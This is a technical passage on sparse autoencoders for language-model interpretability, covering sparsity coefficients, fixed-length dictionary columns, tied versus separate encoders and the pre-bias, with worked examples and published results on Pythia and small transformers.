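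Too much sparsity causes a different problem, in which the true dictionary has the higher error. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built data from 50 orthogonal features, with 11 active on average. They trained a newer kind of autoencoder that fixes the average number of active latents directly, and set that number to five. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder they built by hand from the true features. Choosing between the two by error at this sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary. The trained autoencoder had lower error because it blended correlated features. If two features usually occur together and only one latent may fire, a column that points between them captures some of both, while either true column misses the other feature entirely.

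### Choosing λ without knowing the features

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge looked for signs of success that would still be available on a real language model, and proposed three.

The first was the appearance of dead latents. On the artificial data, they appeared when either the dictionary or the coefficient became too large, and almost never when the dictionary had no more columns than there were true features. Among dictionaries with no dead latents, the largest one with the highest coefficient had exactly 512 columns and an α of 0.177, well inside the range that worked.

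The second they called loss stickiness. As α rose, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant for a while and then jumped. The L1 term was also flat over a range of α before falling to zero as the last latents stopped firing. Recovery was good where both terms were flat. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found something similar in 2025 with another newer design, whose L0 stayed near the true value over a wide range of sparsity coefficients.

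The third sign was agreement between dictionaries. Two autoencoders that learn the same columns from different starting points have probably both found the true features, because a dictionary can be wrong in many different ways. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge computed the MMCS between each dictionary and the larger ones trained on the same data. They expected it to peak at the right size and coefficient, and report that it did. However, the peak does not seem to identify the right size very well. In their plot, a dictionary with half the right number of columns appears to score at least as high, perhaps because it had learned only the most common features and learned them correctly.

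*Sparse but Wrong* describes a more recent test that also needs no known features. The test takes the dot product of every dictionary column with every centred input, sorts the results, and takes the value at a chosen rank, well below the results for the few columns that should match each input. If each column represents one feature, this value should be near zero, because most features are absent from most inputs. Columns that mix several features give larger values. On the artificial data with 11 active features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the lowest value at an L0 of 11.

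### From artificial data to small language models

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge then trained autoencoders on the MLP activations of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, and the three signs were inconsistent. No dead latents appeared even with about 100,000 columns, which taken literally would mean the model had more than 100,000 features. The loss dropped sharply at around 1,000 columns and was flat at around 32,000, with no clear peak. The MMCS between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, so autoencoders of different sizes often learned quite different columns. They warned readers to treat the figure of 100,000 with great caution. Sharkey later regretted publishing it because many people seemed to read too much into it.

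Sharkey, Braun and Millidge suggested that the autoencoders might have been too small or insufficiently trained, that the activations might contain noise, or that a feature in a real model might correspond to a spread of directions rather than a single one. In April 2023 they suggested that undertraining was the most likely explanation. For *Minor sparse coding update* (2023), they had trained a much smaller language model, with a 16-dimensional residual stream and MLP layers of 64 neurons. They had also made the artificial data harder, with eight times as many features as dimensions and feature frequencies that followed a power law. The plots for the artificial data and the language model activations now looked much more alike. They estimated, very tentatively, that one layer held between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label.

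This supports the undertraining explanation only weakly, because the language model and the artificial data had both changed since the first comparison. In a random sample of 31 latents, some had specific labels, such as the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr" and the second digit of years such as 1950. But the slides mark six of the 31 as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, and another latent fired on both "rational" and "terrorist".

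Logan Riggs and a collaborator reproduced the results on artificial data in early June 2023. Two weeks later, *(Replication) Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* extended the work to a language model with a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons per MLP layer. It also explained why the agreement between large dictionaries had looked so poor. Some columns had a nearly identical partner in a larger dictionary, while the rest had similarity scores of around 0.25 to 0.4, about what random directions would give. In a dictionary of 512 columns, most had a close partner. A dictionary of 2,048 columns contained more columns with a close partner, but its average score was lower because most of its columns had none. Many of these unmatched columns never fired.

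With more training, the average similarity rose only slowly, although the number of columns with a similarity above 0.9 increased significantly. It was unclear whether the larger dictionaries would ever fully converge. Each repeatable column was spread over about 85 of the 128 neurons, slightly more than a random direction would be, so these columns were not simply individual neurons.

Repeatability is weaker evidence than a match with known features, because two autoencoders that minimise the same loss can learn the same wrong directions. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features* (2024) uses toy models to show how the L1 penalty can favour combinations of features over the features themselves.

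### What made the artificial data easy

The artificial data matched the assumptions of the method exactly. Every data point was a sum of a few fixed directions, with no noise and no curved or spread-out features. All the features had the same range of strengths, and in most experiments the autoencoder had at least as many latents as there were features.

Interference was also mild. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.06. With five features active, the interference along the direction of an absent feature is usually around 0.08, compared with an average strength of 0.5 for a feature that is present. A small negative encoder bias can remove most of this interference, whereas no single bias worked well in the earlier example of two directions with a cosine of 0.6.

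Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed their 2026 benchmark to be more realistic while keeping the features known.

| Property | 2022 data | 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 256 | 768 |
| True features | 512 | 16,384 |
| Average number active | 5 | 34 |
| Frequencies | exponential decay | power law, starting from 40% for the commonest and 0.05% for the rarest |
| Hierarchy | none | 10,880 features arranged in trees |
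| Usual dictionary size | 512 | 4,096 |

The benchmark has far more features per dimension, but its features are not much more crowded, because a 768-dimensional space has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 0.15, compared with about 0.2 in the 2022 data.

The greater difficulty probably comes from the other properties. In a tree, a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when a general one such as "dog" is, a much stronger dependence than in the 2022 data. Many features are rare, and Peigné suspected that rare features were the slowest to learn even in his simpler data. The dictionary is also too small to hold all the features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe this is always true for real language models. They tested five designs on this benchmark, including the standard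 one with an L1 penalty, and none recovered the features perfectly.

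## September 2023: dictionary columns of fixed length

In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, using tied weights and dictionary columns of length 1. The fixed length matters because an L1 penalty does little to enforce sparsity if the columns can grow longer.

### Why the loss needs a constraint

Take any autoencoder with a separate encoder and decoder, and choose one latent and a number c greater than 1. Multiply the latent's dictionary column by c, and divide its encoder row and encoder bias by c. If the value before the ReLU was z, it is now z/c. Because ReLU(z/c) = ReLU(z)/c for any positive c, the latent falls from fᵢ to fᵢ/c. Its contribution to the reconstruction is then

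(fᵢ/c)(c dᵢ) = fᵢdᵢ

exactly as before. The reconstruction error stays the same, and so does L0, since the latent is non-zero on the same inputs. But the latent's L1 penalty has fallen by a factor of c.

Rescaling every latent in this way changes the average loss from E + λS to E + λS/c, where E is the average squared error and S is the average sum of the latents. A larger c always gives a lower loss, so no autoencoder with active latents can be at a minimum. An autoencoder whose latents are always zero has no penalty, but it reconstructs every input as b_d. Any dictionary with a smaller error than that also has a lower loss once its columns are long enough, so the loss has no minimum. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give this rescaling as their reason for constraining the columns.

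Without a constraint on column length, the penalty also no longer distinguishes the right dictionary from a wrong one. On the artificial data from 2022, the penalty was lower for the true features than for the coordinate axes and their negatives only because the axes needed larger latents. If columns can have any length, the latents of both dictionaries can shrink as close to zero as we like, and so can the penalty.

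Gradient descent changes all the weights together, so the encoder can also adjust to the longer columns. Suppose that x = a·d, where d has length 1, and that the dictionary column is c·d. If the latent contributes an amount u to the reconstruction, the latent itself is u/c and the loss is

(a − u)² + (λ/c)u.

This is the one-direction lasso problem with λ/c in place of λ. The best contribution is a − λ/(2c), and the latent should fire only if a > λ/(2c). The results for a = 2 and λ = 1 are as follows.

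| Column length c | Latent | Contribution to x̂ | Squared error | L1 penalty | Loss | Firing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.195 | 1.95 | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01995 | 1.995 | 0.000025 | 0.01995 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Lengthening the columns therefore has the same effect as lowering λ. Exact rescaling leaves L0 unchanged. But once the encoder readjusts, the threshold falls and weaker signals activate the latent. Some of those signals will be interference from other features, so L0 can rise even as the L1 penalty falls.

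Other penalties have the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) shows that rescaling can defeat any smooth penalty that is lowest at zero, and that adding nonlinear layers to the decoder does not generally prevent this. Keeping only the k largest latents avoids the problem, because rescaling does not change how many latents are non-zero, but it makes the loss discontinuous, which may slow training.

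### Fixed length, maximum length and weight penalties

Some researchers require each column to have a length of at most 1, and others require exactly 1. Both constraints give the same optimum for any latent that fires. If its column had a length of 0.5, doubling the column and halving the latent's encoder weights and bias would leave the reconstruction unchanged and halve its L1 penalty, so the best length is 1. The length makes no difference for a latent that never fires.

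*Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) states the constraint on column length as "at most 1" but sets the length to exactly 1 after each gradient step. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic suggested setting a maximum length instead of fixing it, which could help distinguish productive directions from unproductive ones. This is plausible because gradient descent can shorten a column that tends to make the reconstruction worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected no systematic effect on performance, though, and kept the length at exactly 1 for simplicity.

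A penalty on the squared length of each column would also stop unlimited growth, but it would give different latents columns of different lengths. Let c be the length of a latent's column, A the latent's average value over all tokens when c = 1, and w the weight of the new penalty. If the latent's contributions to the reconstruction stay fixed, its total penalty is wc² + λA/c, which is lowest when c³ = λA/(2w). If one latent's A is 1,000 times another's, its column would be 10 times as long and its effective L1 coefficient a tenth as large. The L1 penalty would therefore push common, strong features towards sparsity the least.

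*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the encoder and decoder weights. When every decoder column has length 1, the sum of the squared decoder weights always equals the number of columns, m, so a squared penalty affects only the encoder.

A fixed length also makes latent values easier to compare. Raising a latent by 5 moves the reconstruction by a distance of 5 if its column has length 1, but by 50 if the column has length 10. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend reporting column lengths when comparing dictionaries, especially in experiments that change the language model's behaviour by editing latents.

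### What tied weights already rule out

Cunningham and colleagues normalised their dictionary columns so that training could not reduce the L1 penalty by lengthening them. They also tied the encoder to the decoder, which already rules out the exact rescaling, where a column grows and its encoder row shrinks to compensate. Multiplying a tied column by c also multiplies its encoder row by c, so the linear part of the latent's contribution is multiplied by c².

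The encoder bias can compensate only if the feature always has the same strength. With a = 2, λ = 1 and a tied column of length 10, the product of the encoder row with x is 20, and a bias of −19.805 reduces it to 0.195, the best value in the table above. But if the strength rises to 2.1, the latent becomes 1.195 and contributes 11.95 to the reconstruction, and if it falls to 1.9, the latent is zero. While the latent is active, its contribution changes 100 times as fast as the feature's strength.

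With tied weights, lengthening the columns can still reduce the loss, but by less. If the strength is uniformly distributed between 1 and 3 whenever the feature is present, again with λ = 1, the best tied column has a length of about 1.26. Its average loss is 1.54, compared with 1.75 at length 1. The best length is greater when the strength varies less. The loss therefore has a minimum with tied weights in this example, but the column length still weakens the penalty, by different amounts for different features.

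Fixing the length also affects the angles between columns. Suppose d₁ and d₂ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6, and the input is d₁ + d₂. Without biases, a tied encoder gives both latents a value of 1.6, so the reconstruction is 60% too long. Shortening both columns to about 0.79 would correct this, because their contributions scale with the square of the length and 0.79² × 1.6 is about 1. If the lengths are fixed, training has to increase the angle between the columns instead.

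*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) proves a general version of this result. With tied weights, no biases and two active latents, a sufficiently small gradient step followed by normalisation reduces any overlap between the latents' columns, unless the two contributions are identical. Without normalisation, the step can reduce the interference by changing the columns' lengths instead, so the overlap may not fall. Reducing the overlap is not always desirable, since the language model's own feature directions may overlap. An encoder bias can also reduce the interference. In the example, a bias of −0.6 reduces both latents to 1 and makes the reconstruction exact, but the same bias would reduce the latent too much if only one feature were active.

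Costa and Tolooshams also measured how much these restrictions affect reconstruction. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the 768-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-160M, keeping every column at length 1. The autoencoders used four newer designs that have no L1 penalty and target a set number of active latents, here about 40 to 45. With tied weights and no encoder bias, they left 10.0% to 12.6% of the variance unexplained. Adding a bias reduced this to 8.5% to 9.1%. A separately learned encoder without a bias did only slightly better than the tied encoder with one, at 8.3% to 8.8%. On this residual stream, tying the weights reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly as long as the encoder had a bias.

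### Enforcing the constraint during training

Training tends to lengthen the dictionary columns even though the L1 penalty does not directly include them. At the lasso solution, the reconstruction falls short of the input by λ/2 along the direction of every active latent. The gradient of the squared error with respect to dᵢ is −2fᵢ(x − x̂), so its component along dᵢ is −λfᵢ. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so every input that activates the latent lengthens its column. There are several ways to counter this growth.

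One way to fix the columns' length is to normalise them in the forward pass, the calculation that produces x̂. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, divide each stored column by its length before the decoder uses it, with a small minimum divisor to avoid dividing by zero. The stored column can have any length, but only its direction affects the reconstruction, so the gradient is perpendicular to the stored column. The stored columns may lengthen over time, in which case a step of the same size turns them through a smaller angle.

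A simpler method is to take an ordinary gradient step and then rescale every column to length 1. With plain gradient descent and small steps, this has almost the same effect as removing the part of the gradient parallel to each column before taking the step. Costa and Tolooshams show that the results differ only by terms proportional to the square of the step size or smaller.

The equivalence does not hold for Adam, the optimiser that most of these experiments use. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights therefore move by similar amounts whether their gradients are steadily large or steadily small. Bricken and colleagues noticed that resetting the columns to their fixed length discards changes in length that Adam's averages already include, so the gradient Adam uses differs from the gradient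 under the constraint.

Resetting a column's length after an Adam step can turn the column when it should stay still. Suppose a column is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient consistently pushes it to grow without changing direction. The two gradient entries are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, but Adam makes the steps nearly equal. With steps of 0.01, the column moves to (0.81, 0.61), and resetting its length to 1 gives about (0.799, 0.602), which is slightly closer to the diagonal.

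Bricken and colleagues avoided this by removing the parallel part of the gradient before passing it to Adam:

g ← g − (dᵢ · g)dᵢ

where g is the gradient for column dᵢ. In the example, this leaves a gradient of zero, so the column stays where it is. They report a small but real reduction in total loss compared with resetting alone. They give no figure, and they describe the evidence for their training choices in general as intuition and anecdote, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

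Removing the parallel gradient does not keep a column's length at exactly 1. A step of 0.001 at right angles to a column of length 1 increases its length to √(1 + 0.001²). After a million such steps, the number of updates that Bricken and colleagues used, the length would be √2, or about 1.41. Adam also scales each weight separately, which can make the step slightly non-perpendicular. According to Costa and Tolooshams, the usual practice is therefore to remove the parallel gradient before each step and reset the lengths after it. Sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty needed a procedure like this until 2024, when researchers moved the column lengths into the penalty.

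### Sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models

The autoencoder that Cunningham and colleagues used was simpler than the one in the first section:

f = ReLU(W_dᵀx + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f

The autoencoder has no pre-bias or decoder bias, and it uses the same matrix for the encoder and decoder. The researchers expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as the one that represents it, or very similar. Tying the weights also halved the memory needed and left only one direction to interpret for each feature. It did not reduce performance on the residual stream, though they saw some reduction on MLP layers.

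They trained each autoencoder on 5 million to 50 million activation vectors from the Pile, a large public text collection, compared with the 8 billion that Bricken and colleagues used. Each run took less than an hour on one graphics card. In the main interpretability experiments, λ was 0.00086 for the residual stream and 0.00032 for MLP layers. They chose these values partly by counting the latents that fired more than ten times in 10 million activation vectors. With suitable settings, residual stream dictionaries could have at least four times as many latents as dimensions before some latents began to become inactive.

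#### Interpretability scores

GPT-4 read five short pieces of text on which a latent fired strongly and wrote an explanation of what activated the latent. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's values on ten other pieces, five chosen for strong activation and five at random. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" scored 150 latents per residual stream layer and compared them with four other sets of directions: single entries of the activation vector, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. ICA finds directions along which the distribution of values is as far as possible from a bell curve, which tends to favour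 directions whose values are usually near zero and occasionally large.

The autoencoder's latents scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage shrank in later layers. In Pythia-70M, whose layers are numbered 0 to 5, the latents scored about the same as ICA in layer 4 and barely better than the alternatives in the final layer. Single entries of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions.

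High average scores can hide wide variation between latents. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary averaged about 0.31. One for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and one mainly for the number 5 scored 0.57. Another had the explanation "actions performed by a subject or object" and scored −0.11, so the explanation was useless for predicting when the latent fired.

The weaker results in later layers may have causes other than a failure of the autoencoders. Later features may be more complex, or easier to describe by their effect on the next token than by the text that activates them. GPT-4 was given only the activating text, and it was known to have difficulty with patterns that depended on neighbouring tokens.

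Sparsity might have given the latents an unfair advantage. Their encoder biases were always negative in practice, so each latent fired only when the activation vector lay far enough along its direction. A PCA direction without a threshold is active for every vector on one side of zero. Cunningham and colleagues tested versions of PCA and ICA with a fixed number of active directions per token, equal to the average L0 of an autoencoder. Sparsity explained only a small part of the difference in scores. The latents also outscored the other methods when all ten test pieces were random, especially in the early layers, although every method's scores fell.

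Dictionaries with fewer columns than the residual stream has dimensions had latents about as interpretable as those of larger dictionaries, but the larger ones reconstructed more of the activation vector. A dictionary can score high on interpretability without being overcomplete, so high scores alone are not evidence of superposition.

#### Effects on the language model

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affected the model's predictions. They gave Pythia-410M sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so that "Bob" is the natural next word. They then ran the model on the same sentences with another name, such as "Vanessa", in place of "Bob" and recorded its latents. Finally, they edited the residual stream for the original sentence:

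x′ = x + Σ(f̄ᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ

where f̄ᵢ is the latent's value for the changed sentence and the sum covers only the chosen latents. If these latents carry the name, the model's predictions should move towards those for the changed sentence.

The researchers could edit fewer latents than PCA directions to get the same shift in predictions, and the edits were smaller overall. A dictionary trained with λ = 0 did not have this advantage, which is good evidence that sparsity was responsible. But dictionaries with a higher λ could not bring the predictions as close to the target, however many latents they edited. The formula changes only what the dictionary captures, so any information about the name that the autoencoder misses stays unchanged.

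Single latents also had understandable effects. Removing one that fired almost only on apostrophes mainly reduced the model's prediction of "s", as in "let's". This latent did not fire on every apostrophe, and other latents responded to those in words such as "I'll" and "don't". These examples support the claim that latents can correspond to specific uses of punctuation, but they do not show how common such clear cases are, because Cunningham and colleagues searched for them deliberately.

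#### The choice of λ and the information lost

On the artificial data, a flat stretch of reconstruction error had indicated good values of λ, but Cunningham and colleagues found no such stretch on Pythia. As they raised λ, sparsity increased and reconstruction accuracy fell smoothly, which gave no clear reason to prefer one value. They took this smooth tradeoff as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, though they said confirming this would take many more experiments. A smooth curve could also result from averaging over features with different strengths and frequencies, each of which drops out at a different λ.

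The dictionaries also lost information that the language model used. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, and it is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. The loss therefore rose by about 0.47, which is a substantial increase for replacing one layer's activations, even if many of the latents are interpretable.

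Sparse autoencoders worked less well on MLP layers. Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were dead, meaning they never fired. Except in the early layers, a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons might have fewer than half active enough to score, so the active latents no longer formed an overcomplete dictionary. Many latents died even with λ = 0, so the L1 penalty cannot be the only cause.

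Cunningham and colleagues found that more MLP latents stayed active when the encoder and decoder matrices were learned separately instead of tied. Costa and Tolooshams later found the opposite on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. In one of their designs, 17.6% of the latents never fired on the test data with a separate encoder, compared with 0.5% with tied weights and a bias. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the part of the model, the method of enforcing sparsity and the use of a bias in the separate encoder, so it is unclear whether untying the weights generally keeps more latents active.

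## October 2023: a bias subtracted before the encoder

Bricken and colleagues published their autoencoders in October 2023, within weeks of the Pythia results. Like the Pythia autoencoders, theirs kept the dictionary columns at length 1, but they added a separate encoder matrix and the pre-bias b_d, which also serves as the decoder's bias.

### The training recipe

The activations came from a transformer with a single layer, whose MLP has 512 ReLU neurons. The procedure was as follows.

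1. Train the transformer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile.
2. Run it on 40 million passages of text and record the 512 neuron values, after the ReLU, at 250 tokens in each passage. Shuffle the resulting 10 billion activation vectors so that each batch mixes many passages.
3. Choose the number of latents m, from 512 to 131,072, and the L1 coefficient λ. Fill W_e and W_d with random numbers, and set b_d to the geometric median of the data, which is a kind of central point.
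4. Take 8,192 activation vectors that training has not used yet, and compute their latents, reconstructions and average loss.
5. Update W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d with one step of Adam, keeping every dictionary column at length 1.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 a million times, which uses about 8.2 billion vectors. At four points in the first 100,000 steps, also restart the latents that have stopped firing.

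Conjecture's researchers had suspected that their disappointing results on a language model came from too little training. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made the latents "sharper" and easier to interpret, though they judged this subjectively. They also thought it important never to train on the same vector twice.

Their λ of 0.004 is equivalent to about 2 in the usual formula, because they averaged the squared error but summed the L1 penalty. This is easy to miss, since the printed loss contains the plain squared length ‖x − x̂‖² and only a note beneath it mentions the averaging. In the usual formula, 0.004 would give a soft threshold of 0.002, and the penalty would have almost no effect. If λ were 2 with the averaged error, the threshold would be 512 and probably no latent would ever fire.

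The right λ also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation vector doubles the latents but quadruples the squared error, so λ has to double to keep the same balance between the sparsity penalty and the error.

### Why the decoder needs a bias

After the ReLU, the neurons' values are never negative, so every neuron that ever fires has a positive average. The mean activation vector therefore lies away from the origin. Suppose it is 10 units away and the decoder has no bias. Some latents then have to supply those 10 units on every token. With λ = 1, the best value for a single latent pointing towards the mean is 9.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 9.5, for a total of 9.75 per token. Splitting this value among several latents does not reduce the penalty, because with decoder columns of length 1, the latents must add up to at least 9.5 to produce a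 vector of that length.

By comparison, a latent for a feature of strength 2 that appears on 1% of tokens adds 1.5 to the penalty when it fires, or 0.015 on average. Using latents to represent the constant part of the data adds more than 600 times that average, although the constant part carries no information about any particular token. A decoder bias can represent it without adding to the penalty, because the L1 penalty applies only to the latents.

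With the latents fixed, the decoder bias b_d that minimizes the squared error is the average of x − W_d f, the part of the input that the latents do not supply. This is not exactly the mean of the data. For example, suppose that every activation vector is a constant b, plus 10 units of a direction d on one token in ten. The mean is b + d, because d contributes one unit on average, but a good autoencoder has b_d close to b and a latent that supplies d when it is present.

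In this example, the geometric median is a better starting point than the mean. The geometric median minimizes total distance to the data, while the mean minimizes total squared distance, so distant points pull the geometric median less. Nine in ten activation vectors equal b, so the geometric median is b.

The advantage is probably smaller on real activations, where many features are active on every token. The geometric median is an average that weights each vector by the inverse of its distance from the median. If all the vectors are about equally far away, it is close to the ordinary mean. Bricken and colleagues do not explain why they chose the geometric median.

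### Why the encoder subtracts the same vector

A decoder bias is enough to remove the cost of the mean. Subtracting b_d from the input is a separate choice, which makes the encoder work with deviations from the centre. Let μ be the centre of the data and w a latent's encoder row. Without the subtraction, the latent's value before its bias and the ReLU is

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

and the first term is the same on every token. In 512 dimensions, a random row of length 1 typically has a cosine of about ±0.044 with μ, so if μ has length 10, the constant is about ±0.44. Suppose that the deviations along the row follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the encoder bias starts at zero. A latent with a constant of +0.44 then fires on about 99% of tokens, and one with a constant of −0.44 fires on about 1%. How often a latent fires at the start of training therefore depends mostly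 on its chance angle to the mean. With centred inputs, every latent would start at about 50%.

The mean also affects gradient descent. The gradient for an encoder row is a multiple of the input, so a training step on one token x changes the latent's value on another token x′ in proportion to x·x′. With the numbers above, the deviations from the mean have a length of about 4.5, so x·x is about 120 and x·x′ is about 100 for an unrelated token. A step that corrects the latent on one token therefore shifts it almost as much on all the others. Centring the inputs reduces the two products to about 20 and 0.

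### An encoder without a pre-bias can compute the same latents

The pre-bias does not let the autoencoder represent anything new if the encoder has its own bias, because

W_e(x − b_d) + b_e = W_e x + (b_e − W_e b_d).

The expression in brackets is a fixed list of m numbers. An encoder without a pre-bias can use this list as its encoder bias and produce the same latents as the encoder with a pre-bias for every input.

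The triangle example from the first section had b_d = (1, 1) and every entry of b_e equal to −0.2. This makes W_e b_d equal to (1, 0.37, −1.37), so the equivalent encoder bias is (−1.2, −0.57, 1.17). For the first input, (0, 2.73), the product W_e x is (0, 2.37, −2.37). Adding the new bias gives (−1.2, 1.8, −1.2), as before.

The third latent now has a positive bias, although it fires on the same inputs as before. In an autoencoder without a pre-bias, the sign of b_e therefore does not show whether a latent has a firing threshold. The threshold relative to b_d is −(b_e + W_e b_d).

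A published formula may not show whether researchers trained an autoencoder with a pre-bias, since they can merge it into the encoder bias afterwards. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues use an encoder with one part that selects which latents fire and another that sets their values. Both parts subtract the pre-bias. When they rewrite the two parts as a single layer, the formula uses W x + b and the pre-bias no longer appears.

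The pre-bias can change the course of training. Moving b_d by a small vector δ shifts all m values before the ReLU by −W_e δ. Without a pre-bias, training has to adjust m encoder biases separately to get the same shift. Starting b_e at −W_e b_d would give the same latents at the first step, but later steps would differ because the gradient for each encoder row would be a multiple of x instead of x − b_d.

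The pre-bias affects what an autoencoder can represent if the encoder has no bias. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI kept the pre-bias in their ReLU baseline and also used it in a design without an encoder bias, f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d)), which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If k = 1, the decoder columns are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), the encoder rows equal those columns, and the data is centred on (3, 0), then a token with two units of the second feature has the activation vector (3, 2). Without the subtraction, the two values are 3 and 2, so the encoder keeps the first latent, which reflects only the constant offset in the data. Subtracting b_d = (3, 0) changes the values to 0 and 2, so the encoder keeps the second latent, which is the correct one. An encoder bias of (−3, 0) would have the same effect.

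Centring can also matter in matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time by how well each latent's direction fits the still unexplained part of the input. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, Decode Research's guide to the open-source library SAELens, notes that the original matching-pursuit autoencoder had no decoder bias. SAELens adds one and subtracts it from the input because the maintainers feel that centring is a good idea.

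### The evidence for the pre-bias

Bricken and colleagues adopted the pre-bias after tests on artificial data that contained a bias. They were looking for "bounce plots", which a May 2023 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes. These plots compare reconstruction error with a measure of the total information in a solution, for dictionaries of different sizes. On artificial data, the curve bounced when the dictionary size equaled the true number of features, and the learned columns also matched the true ones best at that size. When the data contained a bias, the bounce appeared only after they added a learned bias to both the encoder input and the decoder output.

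Their wording suggests that a decoder bias alone was not enough. If so, the problem probably arose in training, because an autoencoder with a decoder bias and a free encoder bias can represent the same solutions. The test is also fairly different from the intended use. On language model activations, total information did not generally correlate with how interpretable or sparse the latents were, so it was little help in identifying good dictionaries.

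Bricken and colleagues say that observations by Marius Hobbhahn motivated these tests. They probably mean *More findings on memorization and double descent*, a study of small networks that memorise their training data. In its simplest networks, the bias before the ReLU raised all the values to just above zero, so the ReLU did not erase them. The encoder bias in a sparse autoencoder usually does the opposite and keeps latents at zero. In one setting, the results also changed significantly when the bias did not start at zero. These findings are a reason to pay attention to biases and their starting values, but the study did not test a pre-bias.

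Bricken and colleagues list their changes to the standard autoencoder in rough order of importance, with the pre-bias first, ahead of the separate encoder matrix and the restarting of dead latents. But they say they ran no rigorous ablations, which are experiments that remove one part at a time. They introduced the changes at different stages of the project, and these could affect one another.

### Use of the pre-bias after 2023

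Anthropic dropped the pre-bias within six months. In the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the encoder is ReLU(W_e x + b_e), and both biases start at zero. With 131,072 latents on the MLP of a one-layer model, this design recovered 96.4% of the loss at an L0 of about 39, so good results do not require a pre-bias. It is hard to tell whether removing the pre-bias helped, because Anthropic changed many other things at the same time and did not test each one separately. Anthropic thought the most important change was a new way of handling column lengths. The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) had reported that, as a side effect, rarely firing latents could use the pre-bias as an extra negative bias.

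Starting b_d at zero does little harm in a long run. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step if its gradient keeps the same sign. At Anthropic's default rate of 0.00005, an entry of b_d would therefore take about 10,000 steps to go from 0 to 0.5, which is 5% of the default run of 200,000 steps. Anthropic also raised λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, so the full penalty would only apply once b_d was near its target.

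*Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* compares training with and without the pre-bias more directly, on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. With an L1 penalty, simply removing the pre-bias did not help much. With a penalty closer to a count of active latents, f/(f + ε) for a small constant ε, removing it generally helped. Training started better with the pre-bias but ended with a worse result. The tests were informal and the post gives no figures for them, but they fit the algebra in that the pre-bias affects how training proceeds.

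The autoencoder in the January 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still has no pre-bias. Instead, Anthropic measured each latent's values on a sample of the data and set its initial encoder bias so that the latent would fire on a fraction 10,000/m of the inputs. Because each bias offsets that latent's own constant, this removes the accidental differences in firing rate that an uncentred mean causes. The same design also covers networks that predict one set of activations from another, where the decoder bias can't always be subtracted from the input because the input and output may have different numbers of dimensions.

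Others continue to use the pre-bias. It is optional in Decode Research's library, and the guide's basic example for an L1 autoencoder turns it on. In *Training SAEs*, practical notes last updated in November 2025, Stevens recommends starting b_d at zero and subtracting it from the input. The autoencoder can then learn the mean, so users do not need to centre the data themselves. Stevens bases this advice on experience rather than a controlled comparison.

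### A separate encoder matrix

The case for a separate encoder matrix is stronger, because it does let the autoencoder compute latents that tied weights cannot. In the earlier example of two dictionary columns with a cosine of 0.6, each feature also activated the other's latent. A separate encoder can avoid this by using the following row for the first latent:

w₁ = (d₁ − 0.6d₂)/0.64

The dot product of the first latent's encoder row with d₁ is (1 − 0.36)/0.64 = 1, and with d₂ it is (0.6 − 0.6)/0.64 = 0. The first latent therefore measures the first feature correctly, however strong the second feature is. The second latent's row is the same with d₁ and d₂ exchanged.

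The table compares the two encoders with the lasso solution, using λ = 0.4 and encoder biases of −0.2. Each cell gives the latents and then the loss.

| Input | Tied encoder | Separate encoder | Lasso solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | (0.8, 0.4), 0.58 | (0.8, 0), 0.36 | (0.8, 0), 0.36 |
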